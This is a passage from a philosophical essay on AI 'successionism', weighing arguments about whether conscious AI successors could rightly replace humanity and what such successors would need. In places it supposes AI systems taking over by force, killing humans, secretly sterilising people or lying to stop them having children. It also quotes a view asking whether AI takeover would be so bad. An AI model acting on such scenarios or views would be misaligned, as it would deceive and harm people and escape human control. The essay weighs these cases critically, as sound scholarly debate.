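Warren, in the British Psychological Society's research digest, takes the results to suggest that cognitive biases affected participants' answers and that more careful reflection might help. The results support this only if extinction is uniquely bad. An equivalence theorist could say that participants were right to care about the victims and that the prompts led them to count losses that nobody would suffer.

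The infertility version is closest to scenario C, except that it leaves nobody to inherit the world. The result about utopia could support either side on successors. Happier successors would satisfy participants who minded losing a wonderful future whoever lived in it, but not those who assumed the people in the utopia would be human. A better test would describe the same wonderful future twice, once with humans in it and once with conscious machines, and ask about each.

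### Would our work still have a point?

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), gives four kinds of reason to care whether humanity continues: reasons of interest, reciprocity, love and valuation. None depends on a duty to maximize welfare.

Reasons of interest arise because our present activities depend on people who will live after us. Scheffler discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile and an ageing population waits for extinction. The infertility kills nobody, but he thinks most of us would find the prospect "unbearably depressing" and would lose interest in much of what we do. Seeking a cure for cancer or making bridges safer in earthquakes would lose much of its point, while other activities might merely seem less worthwhile.

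In *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, Crocker (2021) changes the ending of the novel so that a band of aliens with few cultural materials of their own crash-lands on Earth when the youngest people are in their seventies. The aliens soon take up human culture, arguing with the locals about whether Hamlet was really mad, and one helps Bob enlarge his collection of beer bottle caps. Crocker thinks the last humans would regret the end of the race much less than if their culture were going to die with them. If the newcomers were AIs instead of aliens, he says, almost everything would depend on whether machines can be conscious, as scenario C assumes they can.

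If posthuman successors replaced humanity, some people's work would keep more of its purpose than others'. A mathematician could leave an unproved conjecture to minds better able to prove it, but a cancer researcher could not leave his work to beings that don't get cancer, though he would still have human patients during his career. Someone restoring a farmhouse so that a family could live there in a hundred years would lose most of her reason for doing it.

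Scheffler also draws the bolder conclusion that the existence of future people we do not know matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. Hiller argues that this rests on a fallacy. At the least, how much something upsets us is an unreliable guide to how much it matters to us. We have had all our lives to get used to the idea that we and our friends will die, whereas universal infertility would come as a shock, so it might upset us more even if we did not care about it more.

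In a review of Scheffler's book, Hilary Greaves asks what kind of reason a "reason of interest" is. It sounds self-interested, as if I should want future people to exist because my life goes better if my work will help them. She finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give such a reason much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects the self-interested reading and says we have an interest in future generations partly because they matter to us.

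Greaves replies that Scheffler's claim could mean two things. If it means that future generations simply matter, it adds nothing to the broadly utilitarian account. If it means that they matter *to us*, it only describes an attachment we have. Neither reading supports much of an objection to scenario C. On the first, happy successors would presumably matter too, and the total view ranks a future with them higher. On the second, people who had lost the attachment would no longer have that reason to object.

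The argument from reciprocity builds on the same dependence. Future people need us to bring them into existence and leave them a habitable world, and we need them to give our work a point. Artificial successors could also take part in this exchange, since they would owe their existence to us just as grandchildren do, and they could give our work a point by taking an interest in what we left behind. If they had no interest in it, reciprocity would give us no reason to want them.

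### Can we love humanity and accept a substitute?

An objection based on love is more promising, because people who love something are not usually satisfied with a better version of it. Scheffler approvingly quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who had a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for human life to continue. Bennett made clear that he wanted there to be animals descended from the humans of his own time, not just animals of roughly our kind. Artificial successors would therefore not qualify, however closely they resembled us.

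It is less clear what exactly we love. Crocker imagines scientists cloning people from Egyptian mummies, which would skip thousands of years of descent, and sees no reason not to love them as fellow humans. He also imagines aliens who kidnap the residents of Kathmandu and raise their descendants without any knowledge of Earth. We might still wish these descendants well and even send them parcels, but they would carry on none of our projects.

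Culture seems to matter as well as biology. Finneron-Burns describes an example from Johann Frick in which humans survive, but each generation starts from scratch without knowing that any came before it. Frick says that the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. R. Jay Wallace similarly argues that we love humanity as a species that has sustained a rich set of cultural and personal meanings over its history, not just as a biological species.

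If Wallace is right, AIs steeped in human culture would preserve part of what we love, but not all of it, because they would not be the species that created that culture. Wallace also says that love of humanity does not give us reasons to care directly about individual future people. It therefore cannot be satisfied simply by creating more happy individuals, human or artificial.

But people can love something and accept that it will end. Someone who loves her father wants him to have a good old age, and may be glad that he dies peacefully with his affairs in order. She doesn't think loving him requires keeping him alive forever. The last people in scenario C could feel much the same about humanity. Their love would make the end sad, but it would not necessarily give them a reason to prevent it.

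Reasons of valuation concern other things that would disappear with us. Scheffler mentions graceful dancing, family celebrations and hilarious jokes, and sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. Some of these things would survive a change of species better than others. The successors could keep *Hamlet* and might understand it, but Wallace points out that the limits of human biology shape nearly all meaningful human activities.

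Computers have played better chess than any human for many years, but people still follow human championships because they want to see what a person can do under pressure. If humanity ended, even much better chess between machines would not replace this. But the successors would have limits of their own, and would probably develop practices that were just as hard to replace. We therefore need to know whether these new practices could make up for the loss of the human ones.

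### The value of humanity itself

Frick thinks humanity's final value gives us a reason to ensure that it survives and flourishes. Unlike a reason based on love, this one would count against scenario C even if everybody had stopped caring about humanity.

Frick uses the idea to solve a problem with the view that humanity should continue only so that there will be more happy lives. On that view, it should make no difference whether many trillions of people live all at once, just before extinction, or the same number live over millions of years. Frick thinks the long history is preferable, because respecting a valuable thing means preserving it rather than multiplying it.

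He thinks humanity is special partly because of its capacities for complex language, rational thought, moral concern, art and science, and its sense of history. Finneron-Burns points out that uploads or AIs could have these capacities too. If humanity's value lies in the capacities, none of that value would be lost in scenario C, and the successors might have more of it than we do. If the value belongs to humanity as the particular bearer of these capacities, no successor could replace it, but we would still need to know why it matters so much who has them.

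A comparison with other species makes the second option more plausible. A biologist who thinks the blue whale is valuable for its own sake would still regret its extinction if engineers replaced it with a larger, more intelligent whale. She values the whale that evolution produced, and the new one would be a different animal. People could value humanity in the same way without claiming that it is better than everything else.

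Following Bernard Williams, Finneron-Burns suggests instead that human bodies may matter because we feel kinship with our own kind. This explains why we would mourn humanity now, but it is less help if the last people no longer feel any kinship. To object to humanity's end in that case, we would need a reason to keep a valuable thing that is independent of anyone's feelings about it.

### Cohen's case for keeping what we have

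G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, tries to supply such a reason. He defends a bias in favour of keeping existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. This conservatism is not a political programme, and Cohen was a Marxist.

Cohen says we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it. His main example was his Oxford college, All Souls. A person can also value something because of its special relation to her. Cohen had used the same eraser since he became a lecturer in the 1960s and would have hated to lose it, although any shop could have sold him a better one. He adds, more briefly, that we must accept some things as given and cannot shape everything to our wishes.

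Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites Cohen and Frick for the view that it is appropriate to value humanity itself in this way. All Souls College is a useful comparison because it outlasts all its fellows. Everybody alive today will die whether or not humanity continues, so a conservative would be preserving the species and its way of life, which pass from one generation to the next. Scenario C would end both and replace them with something better.

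A review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as non-absolute, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen declining to say how much weight it should carry against other considerations. Most people who would refuse to demolish a medieval church for a slightly finer building would allow it for a hospital that could not go anywhere else. A modest bias would protect humanity from successors who were a little better than us, but probably not from those in the earlier numerical example, whose total welfare was ten times that of humans.

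### Is this only a bias towards the status quo?

People often prefer what they already have, for no good reason. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990), students who had just received a coffee mug typically asked about twice as much for it as other students were willing to pay, though changing hands had not made the mugs more valuable. Cohen's conservatism may be this habit stated as a principle.

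Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If people object to changing something in one direction, we should ask whether they would change it in the other. If they reject both changes, they need to explain why things happen to be best as they are.

To test scenario C in a similar way, suppose that happy artificial beings had always lived on Earth, and somebody proposed that they die out and leave it to humans, who would fall ill, quarrel and die at around ninety. Hardly anyone would support this. Our preference for humans in the real world then seems to depend on humans already being here.

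Cohen could reply that this is his point. He thinks existing valuable things deserve to continue whether or not they are the best possible, so he would protect the artificial beings in the imaginary case and humans in the real one. This answer is consistent, but so were the students with the mugs. A defender of Cohen needs to show that humanity is more like a friend, whom it would be wrong to exchange for a better one, than like a mug.

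In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) appeals to the pain of losing something we are attached to. We become attached to things that are part of our lives, and nobody is yet attached to the replacement. This difference is real, but it would give the last people in scenario C no reason to continue humanity if they were no longer attached to it.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as part of a thing's value. A thousand-year-old church has a history that a new one lacks. Humanity has a very long history, and successors would start with almost none of their own. But a large enough gain in welfare could then outweigh the loss of historical significance. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) also argues that certain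 properties of a thing can directly make it worth conserving, so we need not appeal to its being the status quo.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers what he calls object-affecting conservatism, which resembles person-affecting views about future people. On this view, destroying a valuable thing is bad for that thing, but failing to create a replacement is not bad for anything, because the replacement does not exist.

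This is probably the best reply to the charge of bias, because it gives a reason for existing things and possible things to count differently. But in scenario C no existing person is harmed, so the reply applies only if an outcome can be bad for humanity without being bad for any human. We sometimes talk this way, as when we say a language suffered from being banned in schools. But it is unclear whether this describes a harm to the language itself or only to the people who wanted to speak it.

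### Unfinished work and debts to the past

Bennett also said it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because some of its long-term endeavours are unfinished. Many people feel this way about science. A complete theory of physics would be a great achievement, and it would be frustrating to die out shortly before anyone found it.

Successors could make up for humanity's unfinished projects more than for most other losses. If the project is a theory of physics, it matters little who finishes it, and better minds would probably get there sooner. But successors could not finish the project of world peace, because once humans are gone, the peoples who were fighting can no longer be reconciled. Even without successors, unfinished projects would stop being a reason for humanity to continue if it completed the great ones.

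Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that we owe it to past generations to continue humanity. Those generations made sacrifices for people who would come later, and on this view they entrusted us with a duty to get as much value as possible from what they gave up. This is a stronger argument than Marvin Minsky's appeal to our debt to evolution, because soldiers, reformers and parents, unlike evolution, had aims for those who came after them.

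In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022), Finneron-Burns criticises the argument on two grounds. She says that "realising the benefits" of a sacrifice is ambiguous. A man who died to free his country may have achieved everything he wanted once his grandchildren grew up free, even if no further generations followed. She also says that the argument assumes without support that people benefit from being brought into existence.

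The duty could also favour artificial successors. If we must get as much value as possible from what earlier people left us, and these successors would get far more from it, then perhaps we should leave it to them. Kaczmarek and Beard could answer that those who made the sacrifices meant to benefit other humans, which is surely true of many of them, particularly parents. But some people have worked for the sake of truth or beauty, and would be glad for anyone at all to enjoy the results.

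### Who would be wronged?

A great loss can occur without anyone acting wrongly. Finneron-Burns developed this possibility in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can reject a principle, and only because of what it would mean for them.

People who will never exist can't object to anything on these grounds, and no one can reject a principle merely because the universe would contain less art or science. People who already exist can object to dying early, to suffering, and to losing the hope that their work and families will continue. Scenario D is therefore wrong on this account, but scenario C is not, as long as it affects existing people only in ways they have accepted.

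Contractualism can also judge cases between the two. Suppose AIs secretly made everyone infertile and then looked after the last humans with great kindness. They would kill nobody, and the result would be the same as in scenario C, but anyone who had wanted children could reject a principle that allowed this. People could make a similar complaint if the AIs had lied to persuade them to stop having children.

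Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Finneron-Burns and Frick wrongly assume that merely possible people have no claim to exist. They draw on Parfit's suggestion that existence can be good for someone even if it is not *better* for them than never having existed. If possible people do have such claims, it could be wrong to let humanity end even when everyone alive agrees. But possible AIs would have such claims too, so refusing scenario C to meet the claims of possible humans would leave unmet those of the happier beings who might have taken their place. This objection makes extinction without successors look worse, but it does not obviously favour humans over successors.

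In her later work on the meaning of "humanity", Finneron-Burns says that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than humans becoming extinct. This is compatible with her contractualism because it concerns how good the outcome is, not whether anyone has acted wrongly. Someone who accepts both views would regard scenario C as a disaster but think it permissible to bring about.

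Handfield argues that the most important reasons for prolonging our species are partial, and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects that in time they will favour ending the species sooner, for example if successors arrive who could make better use of the Earth. Our descendants might then have a duty to their families and friends to carry on, and an impartial duty to stop.

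## What would a successor need in order to be worth having?

Handfield's impartial case for ending the species depends on what the successors are like. In all four scenarios, we assumed that the heirs were conscious and lived better lives than ours. People building real successors would have no guarantee of either. They might leave the world to machines that feel nothing, or to machines that feel a great deal but care only about things we would find pointless or cruel.

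In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander describes two extremes. In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly. They have political squabbles, monuments, and art as far beyond us as *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious machine whose only goal is making paperclips kills everyone and erases all records of human history, because it can use the atoms. Alexander expects something in between, and would call it a catastrophe or "basically fine" depending on which features it shared with each.

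Some successionists set no conditions on what replaces us. If Anyone Builds It's *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities…* quotes a speaker, Sutton, who imagines AIs that refuse to cooperate, take over and kill us all, and asks whether that would be so bad. People who do set conditions disagree about what to require.

### Is greater ability enough?

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur who hosts a podcast called The Trajectory, popularised the phrase "worthy successor". He describes it as surpassing all humans combined in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value. By "subsequently", he seems to imply that moral value follows from ability. That is doubtful, because bacteria have survived far longer than we have and a chess program can beat any human, but neither is worth more than a person.

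Faggella's fuller account is better. Wired reported that at a gathering he held in San Francisco in June 2025, he named two traits a successor must have. It must be conscious, and it must have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep evolving and to create new kinds of experience. These conditions rule out the paperclip machine, but not a conscious tyrant who keeps inventing new forms of cruelty.

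Faggella has held several invitation-only symposia on the idea, including one at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Some speakers reject his premise. Vox reported in an article on successionists that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said at one of these events that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

Faggella told the Wall Street Journal that opposable thumbs will not be the "eternal locus of all moral value". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* objects that people like him treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone, yet presuppose that humans and other conscious beings ultimately matter. These views are compatible, because humans can matter and still have successors. But if consciousness makes a successor valuable, it makes us valuable too, so Faggella needs a further reason to think we should give way.

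The astronomer Martin Rees seems to require less of a successor. The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* reports his belief that humanity is a stepping stone to designed minds that will build their own successors, and that the real tragedy would be to waste the chance to seed a more diverse and potent future. The condition in the episode's title would be far too weak as a complete test, because mice are probably conscious and nobody thinks we should step aside for them.

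A successor with more moral value than humanity would need more of whatever gives a being its value, and philosophers disagree about what that is. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel considers pleasure, rationality and the capacity to flourish in activities such as close friendship. A machine that did nothing except enjoy itself might rank far above us if pleasure is the standard, but below us if the standard is rationality or flourishing. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of three recent books on the moral claims of animals and AIs, points out that some respectable ethical principles seem to imply a radical demotion of humanity. Readers can accept the demotion or take it as evidence that the principles are wrong.

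### Do successors have to be individuals, or artists?

Alexander's first condition is consciousness. He writes that its permanent disappearance from the universe would be a loss, maybe a total one. He hopes that any mind able to outcompete us would be at least as conscious as we are, but thinks consciousness might occur in only a tiny subset of the useful ways of processing information.

He would also be more willing to accept AIs if they were clearly many distinct individuals. Modern AI seems on track for this, since a company can run millions of instances of one model, but he is unsure whether the instances would be more like the citizens of a nation or the parts of a hive mind. On the total view, it should not matter whether welfare belongs to one mind or billions. Someone who values friendship or disagreement will think it matters, because both require more than one mind.

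Alexander's remaining condition is that art, science, philosophy and curiosity survive. Some of these would arise from almost any goal. Even the paperclip machine would study physics to build better paperclip factories. Art is less secure, because if humans make it mostly to impress one another, AIs without our kind of individuality might never start, and music may be a by-product of how the human brain works. A developer who optimised an AI solely for one task could remove all of this without noticing.

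A successor without art may still be worth having. A world of contented, affectionate beings with no music seems to lack something, but most of us would still prefer it to a world of brilliant, miserable composers. Art may be a reason to prefer one acceptable successor over another, whereas a world without consciousness might not be worth creating at all.

### Would we be glad if it got what it wanted?

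In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano focused on the successor's aims. He defined an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its users want. He saw two ways a universe full of AIs could be good. The AIs might be aligned and carry out human wishes, or they might pursue their own wishes and flourish in a way that we could be happy about. He called AIs of the second kind good successors.

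Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thought this feeling came from comparing AIs to children, and that one could just as accurately compare them to corporations. We might get an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit, rather than our automated children making strange art. He claimed only that neither comparison settles the matter.

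Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, thinks that the pessimists rely on a stereotype of their own, either a paperclip maximiser or an AI with random preferences. He cites his own Twitter poll as evidence that this stereotype shapes opinion among effective altruists. He has a point that AIs trained on human writing are unlikely to have random aims. But training may still give them aims we would not admire, as the corporate example shows.

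To show that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, Christiano imagined people simulating the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then showing its members the real world and giving them control of it. Although these beings would be minds in a computer with values of their own, Christiano thought it might be right to trust them, by a version of the golden rule. If we were the simulated ones, we would want our simulators to trust us with their world.

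The rule needs a safeguard, because handing the world to a civilisation that would pass it on to anyone is no better than choosing an heir at random. The builders should look for beings who would hand over control in the same situation, but only to others who met the same standard. Because the test refers to itself, the builders could apply it directly only by simulating a civilisation that was simulating another. Christiano replied that they could rerun the simulation many times and study how its people behaved under different conditions.

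Nobody can run such a simulation, but the idea behind it also applies to ordinary AIs. We can ask how a successor would treat us, or anyone else in its power, if it had nothing to gain from treating them well, and an AI that would seize the Earth from its makers clearly fails that test.

Christiano also disagreed with those who put consciousness first. When a reader suggested that the most important work was to predict how much experience different futures would contain, he answered that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experience, because a very powerful AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. If it is conscious and happy but wants only paperclips, it will turn billions of galaxies into paperclips, and the only happy mind will be its own. He thought that even if its projects happened to involve conscious workers, nobody would be trying to make their lives go well, so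 we should not expect much value from them.

### How alien may a successor be?

If a good successor does not have to share our preferences, we need to know how far its preferences can differ from ours before its future stops being worth anything to us. Carlsmith (2024) treats this as a question about both trust and respect in the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He begins with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska until one of them killed him. Treadwell was right that the bears deserved gentleness, but he misjudged how safe he was. An AI could likewise have moral status without being fit to run the world.

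Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, argues that human values are fragile. A powerful mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. On this view, almost any alien mind would produce a future we would consider worthless.

In *An even deeper atheism*, one of the essays in the series, Carlsmith extends this argument to humans, who also differ from one another in their values. If a small difference in values leads to a worthless future once someone has unlimited power, then your neighbour's ideal universe may be nearly worthless to you. Accepting this conclusion gives us a reason not to give unlimited power to anybody, including humans. Readers who doubt it should also doubt that every alien mind would ruin the future.

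Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of treating AIs as an enemy tribe and of wanting too much control over the values of future generations. Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible, but thinks it points to a real discomfort. A reader's summary, *1-page outline of Carlsmith’s otherness and control series*, lists several attitudes we might take. We could trust that the universe, or the AIs, will turn out to be good. We could accept that all future beings will be alien to us and stop worrying. Or we could rely on ideas of goodness and niceness, or on growth and harmony.

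If we stopped worrying about what our successors value, we would have to accept even a machine that only makes paperclips. It would be better to require that successors be nice. One civilisation might feel its greatest joy in arranging magnetic fields into patterns we can't perceive, while its members look after one another and leave their neighbours alone. Another might love Mozart and keep slaves. Most of us would rather leave a galaxy to the first, although its pleasures mean nothing to us. This suggests that a successor's tastes can be very strange if it is conscious and treats others decently.

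The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel would not accept the magnetic beings. In an essay in Berfrois, he proposes a "Shakespeare test", which a future civilisation passes if it still reflects aspects of Shakespeare's work and can appreciate it. If families, lovers and enemies had changed so much that Shakespeare had nothing to say about them, Hoel would regard the result as a horror, even if life continued. His test shows whether the future would be familiar to us. That matters to people who want human life to continue in some form, but the test doesn't show whether the future's inhabitants are doing well.

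Carlsmith's own idea of a successor is a whole civilisation rather than a single being with the right traits. In The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, he describes a civilisation that grows wiser, with AI helping people to think more clearly and become better philosophers. Humans would need to keep the ability to find out what a perfect heir looks like, but they would not need to know today.

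| Proposal | What the successor needs | What could pass and still be bad |
|---|---|---|
| Faggella | Greater ability than all of humanity, consciousness, and continual development | An inventive tyrant |
| Alexander | Consciousness, individuality, art, science, philosophy and curiosity, preferably with no takeover by force | A cultured society that keeps slaves |
| Christiano | Aims that we could be glad to see fulfilled | Nothing in principle, but people could misjudge the aims |
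| Hoel | A life that Shakespeare could still speak to | A world as murderous as the tragedies |
| Carlsmith | A civilisation that becomes wiser | One that does great harm before it learns better |

### Would a poor successor be better than none?

Lavazza and Vilaça want artificial successors only as insurance against extinction, so these successors could fall well short of the standards above and still be better than nothing. Instead of uploading anyone, people would give an AI system as much knowledge as possible and dispositions typical of human beings at their best, then leave it to carry on.

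The bioethicist Alexandre Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that successors would work as insurance against a disaster caused by AI itself. A hostile superintelligence would probably try to take the successors' computers for its own purposes. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might be ready in time to resist it, but Erler replies that such a network could presumably have saved humanity too. They also suggest that the hostile AI might itself be a tolerable heir. Erler considers this unlikely, since in the standard scenarios the AI is an unconscious tool that pursues a badly specified goal, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure sooner.

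Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answer that people can prepare successors and try to prevent extinction at the same time. They add that safety is just as much a problem for Erler, because an AI built to save us might recognise a threat and make it worse. They are right, but this doesn't answer his objection, because preparing successors is still much better insurance against pandemics and a ruined climate than against AI.

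Erler's other objection concerns successors without consciousness. He grants that if survival requires only a continuing chain of memories, beliefs and desires, as some theories hold, and a machine can have these without feeling anything, then we could survive human extinction as "AI zombies". We might even go on gaining knowledge and skill. But Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, unaware of everything we did, even if we wrote a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also imagines a world where programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, make unprecedented advances in every field with no conscious observer, and it is hard to see what would be good about such a world.

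The philosopher Walter Glannon asked in a separate commentary whether value could emerge from such successors. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that beings who feel nothing could still have instrumental value, as witnesses to what humans did and as builders who might one day create conscious life, either in machines or by repeating the natural processes that produced it on Earth. The argument about witnesses is weak, since a witness who experiences nothing is more like an archive. The argument about builders is much stronger, because a machine that filled a dead planet with happy creatures would have done something very good even if it felt nothing itself. This supports Christiano's view that a successor's aims can matter more than its experiences.

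Glannon also doubted that the successors would be better than us, and Lavazza and Vilaça agree that nothing guarantees it. They expect successors to start with less selfishness and fewer biases. But the successors would need some freedom to cope with a changed world, and nobody can predict what society they would form. People would also disagree about which human traits to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that machine learning could make this choice more effective and less controversial, but someone would still have to decide which traits count as good.

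In reply to Erler, they mention a different kind of successor that would combine digital devices with brain organoids, which are small pieces of lab-grown, brain-like tissue. Such a hybrid might have a better claim to consciousness than a silicon machine, but if it needed living cells, it would also be harder to keep alive on a planet where those cells could not survive.

### Why is consciousness so hard to check?

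Faggella, Rees, Alexander and Erler all put consciousness at or near the top of their lists, because without it nothing can feel good or bad to the successor. It is also the trait we are least able to verify, since we have no accepted test of whether an AI feels anything.

We can't establish that an AI is conscious just by asking it, because language models learn from text by conscious people and can describe pain and joy fluently whether or not they have either. In an experiment at Anthropic in 2025, Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produced inside a model, inserted the pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that some models have limited access to their own internal states. A conscious being would need such access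 to report its experience, but a machine could have it without experiencing anything.

In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed looking inside the systems instead. They take scientific theories of human consciousness and work out which features matter under each one. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a central system of limited capacity broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Researchers can look for such a system in an AI's design. The more features they find, and the more theories those features come from, the more likely the AI is to be conscious.

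The method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues instead that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He concludes that artificial consciousness is unlikely along current trajectories, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If he is right, a digital successor of the kind companies now build could have every feature on the list without being conscious.

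Critics of AI consciousness such as Seth sometimes appeal to autopoiesis, a term from biology for the way an organism continually produces and maintains itself. Schwitzgebel replies in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* that he does not see why consciousness should require this, and that engineers could design a standard AI system to have a minimal form of it anyway. His example weakens the claim that no ordinary computer could be autopoietic, but it doesn't show that an autopoietic computer would feel anything. In *AI and Consciousness* (2025), he predicts that we will soon have AI systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, and that we will not know which theories are correct.

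Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that a computer could in principle have subjective experience, and about a 50% chance that one would by 2050. Many of the respondents already worked on digital minds and may take the possibility more seriously than other scientists do. Their estimates are also of little help in judging whether a particular machine is conscious.

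### How much is a doubtful successor worth?

We can combine these uncertainties in a simple calculation. Let c be the chance that the successor is conscious, g the chance that its aims are good if it is, and V the value of its future if it meets both conditions. If every other outcome is worth nothing, then

expected value of the successor's future = c × g × V

If a human future is worth 1, V is 10, because the artificial beings in the earlier comparison had ten times the total welfare of humans. With illustrative values of 0.4 for c and 0.5 for g, the expected value of replacement is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2, twice that of the human future. If c were 0.1 instead, it would be 0.5, and humanity should not be replaced. With V at 10, replacement has the higher expected value only if c × g exceeds 0.1.

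The expected value of 2 depends on counting the other outcomes as zero. A conscious successor with bad aims might fill the world with suffering. The probability of that outcome is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it is as bad as the good outcome is good, its value is −10, and the expected value falls from 2 to 0. So consciousness in a successor is a risk as well as a benefit, because it makes misery possible.

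A very large V creates a different problem. If the successor's future could be a million times as valuable as ours, a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting both conditions gives an expected value 1,000 times that of ours. Maximizing expected value then seems to require giving up humanity for a very small chance of success. Many people would refuse such a gamble, and some philosophers think that a theory that requires it must be mistaken. But even someone who accepts the gamble does not have to take it immediately.

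### What do people gain by waiting?

Humanity can still hand over to successors later, but if it dies out and leaves the Earth to unconscious machines, nobody will be there to correct the mistake. Economists say that waiting has option value in such cases. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) showed that someone deciding whether to develop a wilderness should count the lost chance to act on later information, because the development may be irreversible.

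In the example, suppose that people wait fifty years and then know for certain whether the successor is conscious and has good aims. There is a 20% chance that it meets both conditions, in which case they hand over the world, an outcome worth 10. Otherwise they keep the human future, which is worth 1. The expected value of waiting is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 2 for acting now. The table shows what partial knowledge would be worth if the two conditions are independent and a successor that fails either one is worth nothing.

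| What people learn before they decide | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Whether the successor's aims are good | 2.5 |
| Whether it is conscious | 2.6 |
| Both | 2.8 |

Waiting is therefore useful only if people learn something. Schwitzgebel's doubts about consciousness reduce the benefit but do not remove it, since people could still study the successor's aims. The case for waiting is much stronger if a conscious successor with bad aims would be worth −10, because acting now is then worth 0, while waiting for full knowledge is still worth 2.8.

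Successionists can answer that if the successors would be ten times as well off as we are, every year before they arrive has only a tenth of the welfare it could have had. How much this matters depends on how long the future lasts. If it lasts a thousand years, a fifty-year wait lowers the 2.8 to about 2.7. The wait becomes a mistake on this ground alone only if the whole future is shorter than about 113 years. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that although delay forfeits an enormous number of possible lives, a utilitarian should accept more than ten million years of it to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point.

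In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen appeals to the interests of people who are already alive. He writes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. About sixty million people die every year, so a delay could mean a great many deaths if AI can cure diseases. This is a reason to build AI that helps humans, but people can want better medicine from AI without wanting it to inherit the Earth.

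A stronger reply is that while careful people study the problem, someone else might build a worse successor that takes over by force. If the chance of this during the fifty years is r, and such a takeover is worth nothing, waiting is worth 2.8 × (1 − r). That is better than acting now as long as r is below about 29%, or roughly 0.7% a year. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is 1% should not wait fifty years, although a twenty-year wait would still be worthwhile if it taught people as much. The risk also depends on what governments do, so people have as much reason to restrain reckless builders as to hurry.

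Faggella does not use this argument to defend a race to build AI. He told Wired that his group advocates "the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", to make sure it goes in the right direction. Alexander similarly thinks that the AIs he could accept will not appear by default, and that making a successor we can be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust with humanity's fate.

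That work also raises a moral problem, because researchers may need to confine, deceive and alter an AI, and delete copies of it, to find out whether it has good aims. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI alignment vs AI ethical treatment*, argue that if AI systems merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both creating dangerous ones and mistreating them. The tests may do more harm to candidates that are more likely to be conscious.

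Successionists can also object that if no evidence could ever prove a machine is conscious, people who insist on proof are rejecting succession while claiming only to postpone it. This objection is fair, and people who recommend waiting should say in advance what evidence would change their minds. That evidence need not amount to proof. We can't prove that other people are conscious either, but we believe they are because they are built as we are and behave as we do. For a machine built differently, we would need a theory of consciousness that we trusted because it already explained consciousness in humans and animals.

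## Does it matter whether we become the successors or are replaced by them?

One attraction of transformation, in which humans or their children become the posthumans, is that we would have less reason to doubt that our successors were conscious. A woman with edited genes still thinks with a living brain, so we can believe in her experiences on the same grounds as anyone else's. Another attraction is that the change would benefit us and our families rather than strangers. Critics answer that it would degrade us or endanger whoever stayed behind, and Émile Torres argues that *Homo sapiens* would soon disappear whether we transformed or were replaced.

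### The case for becoming posthuman

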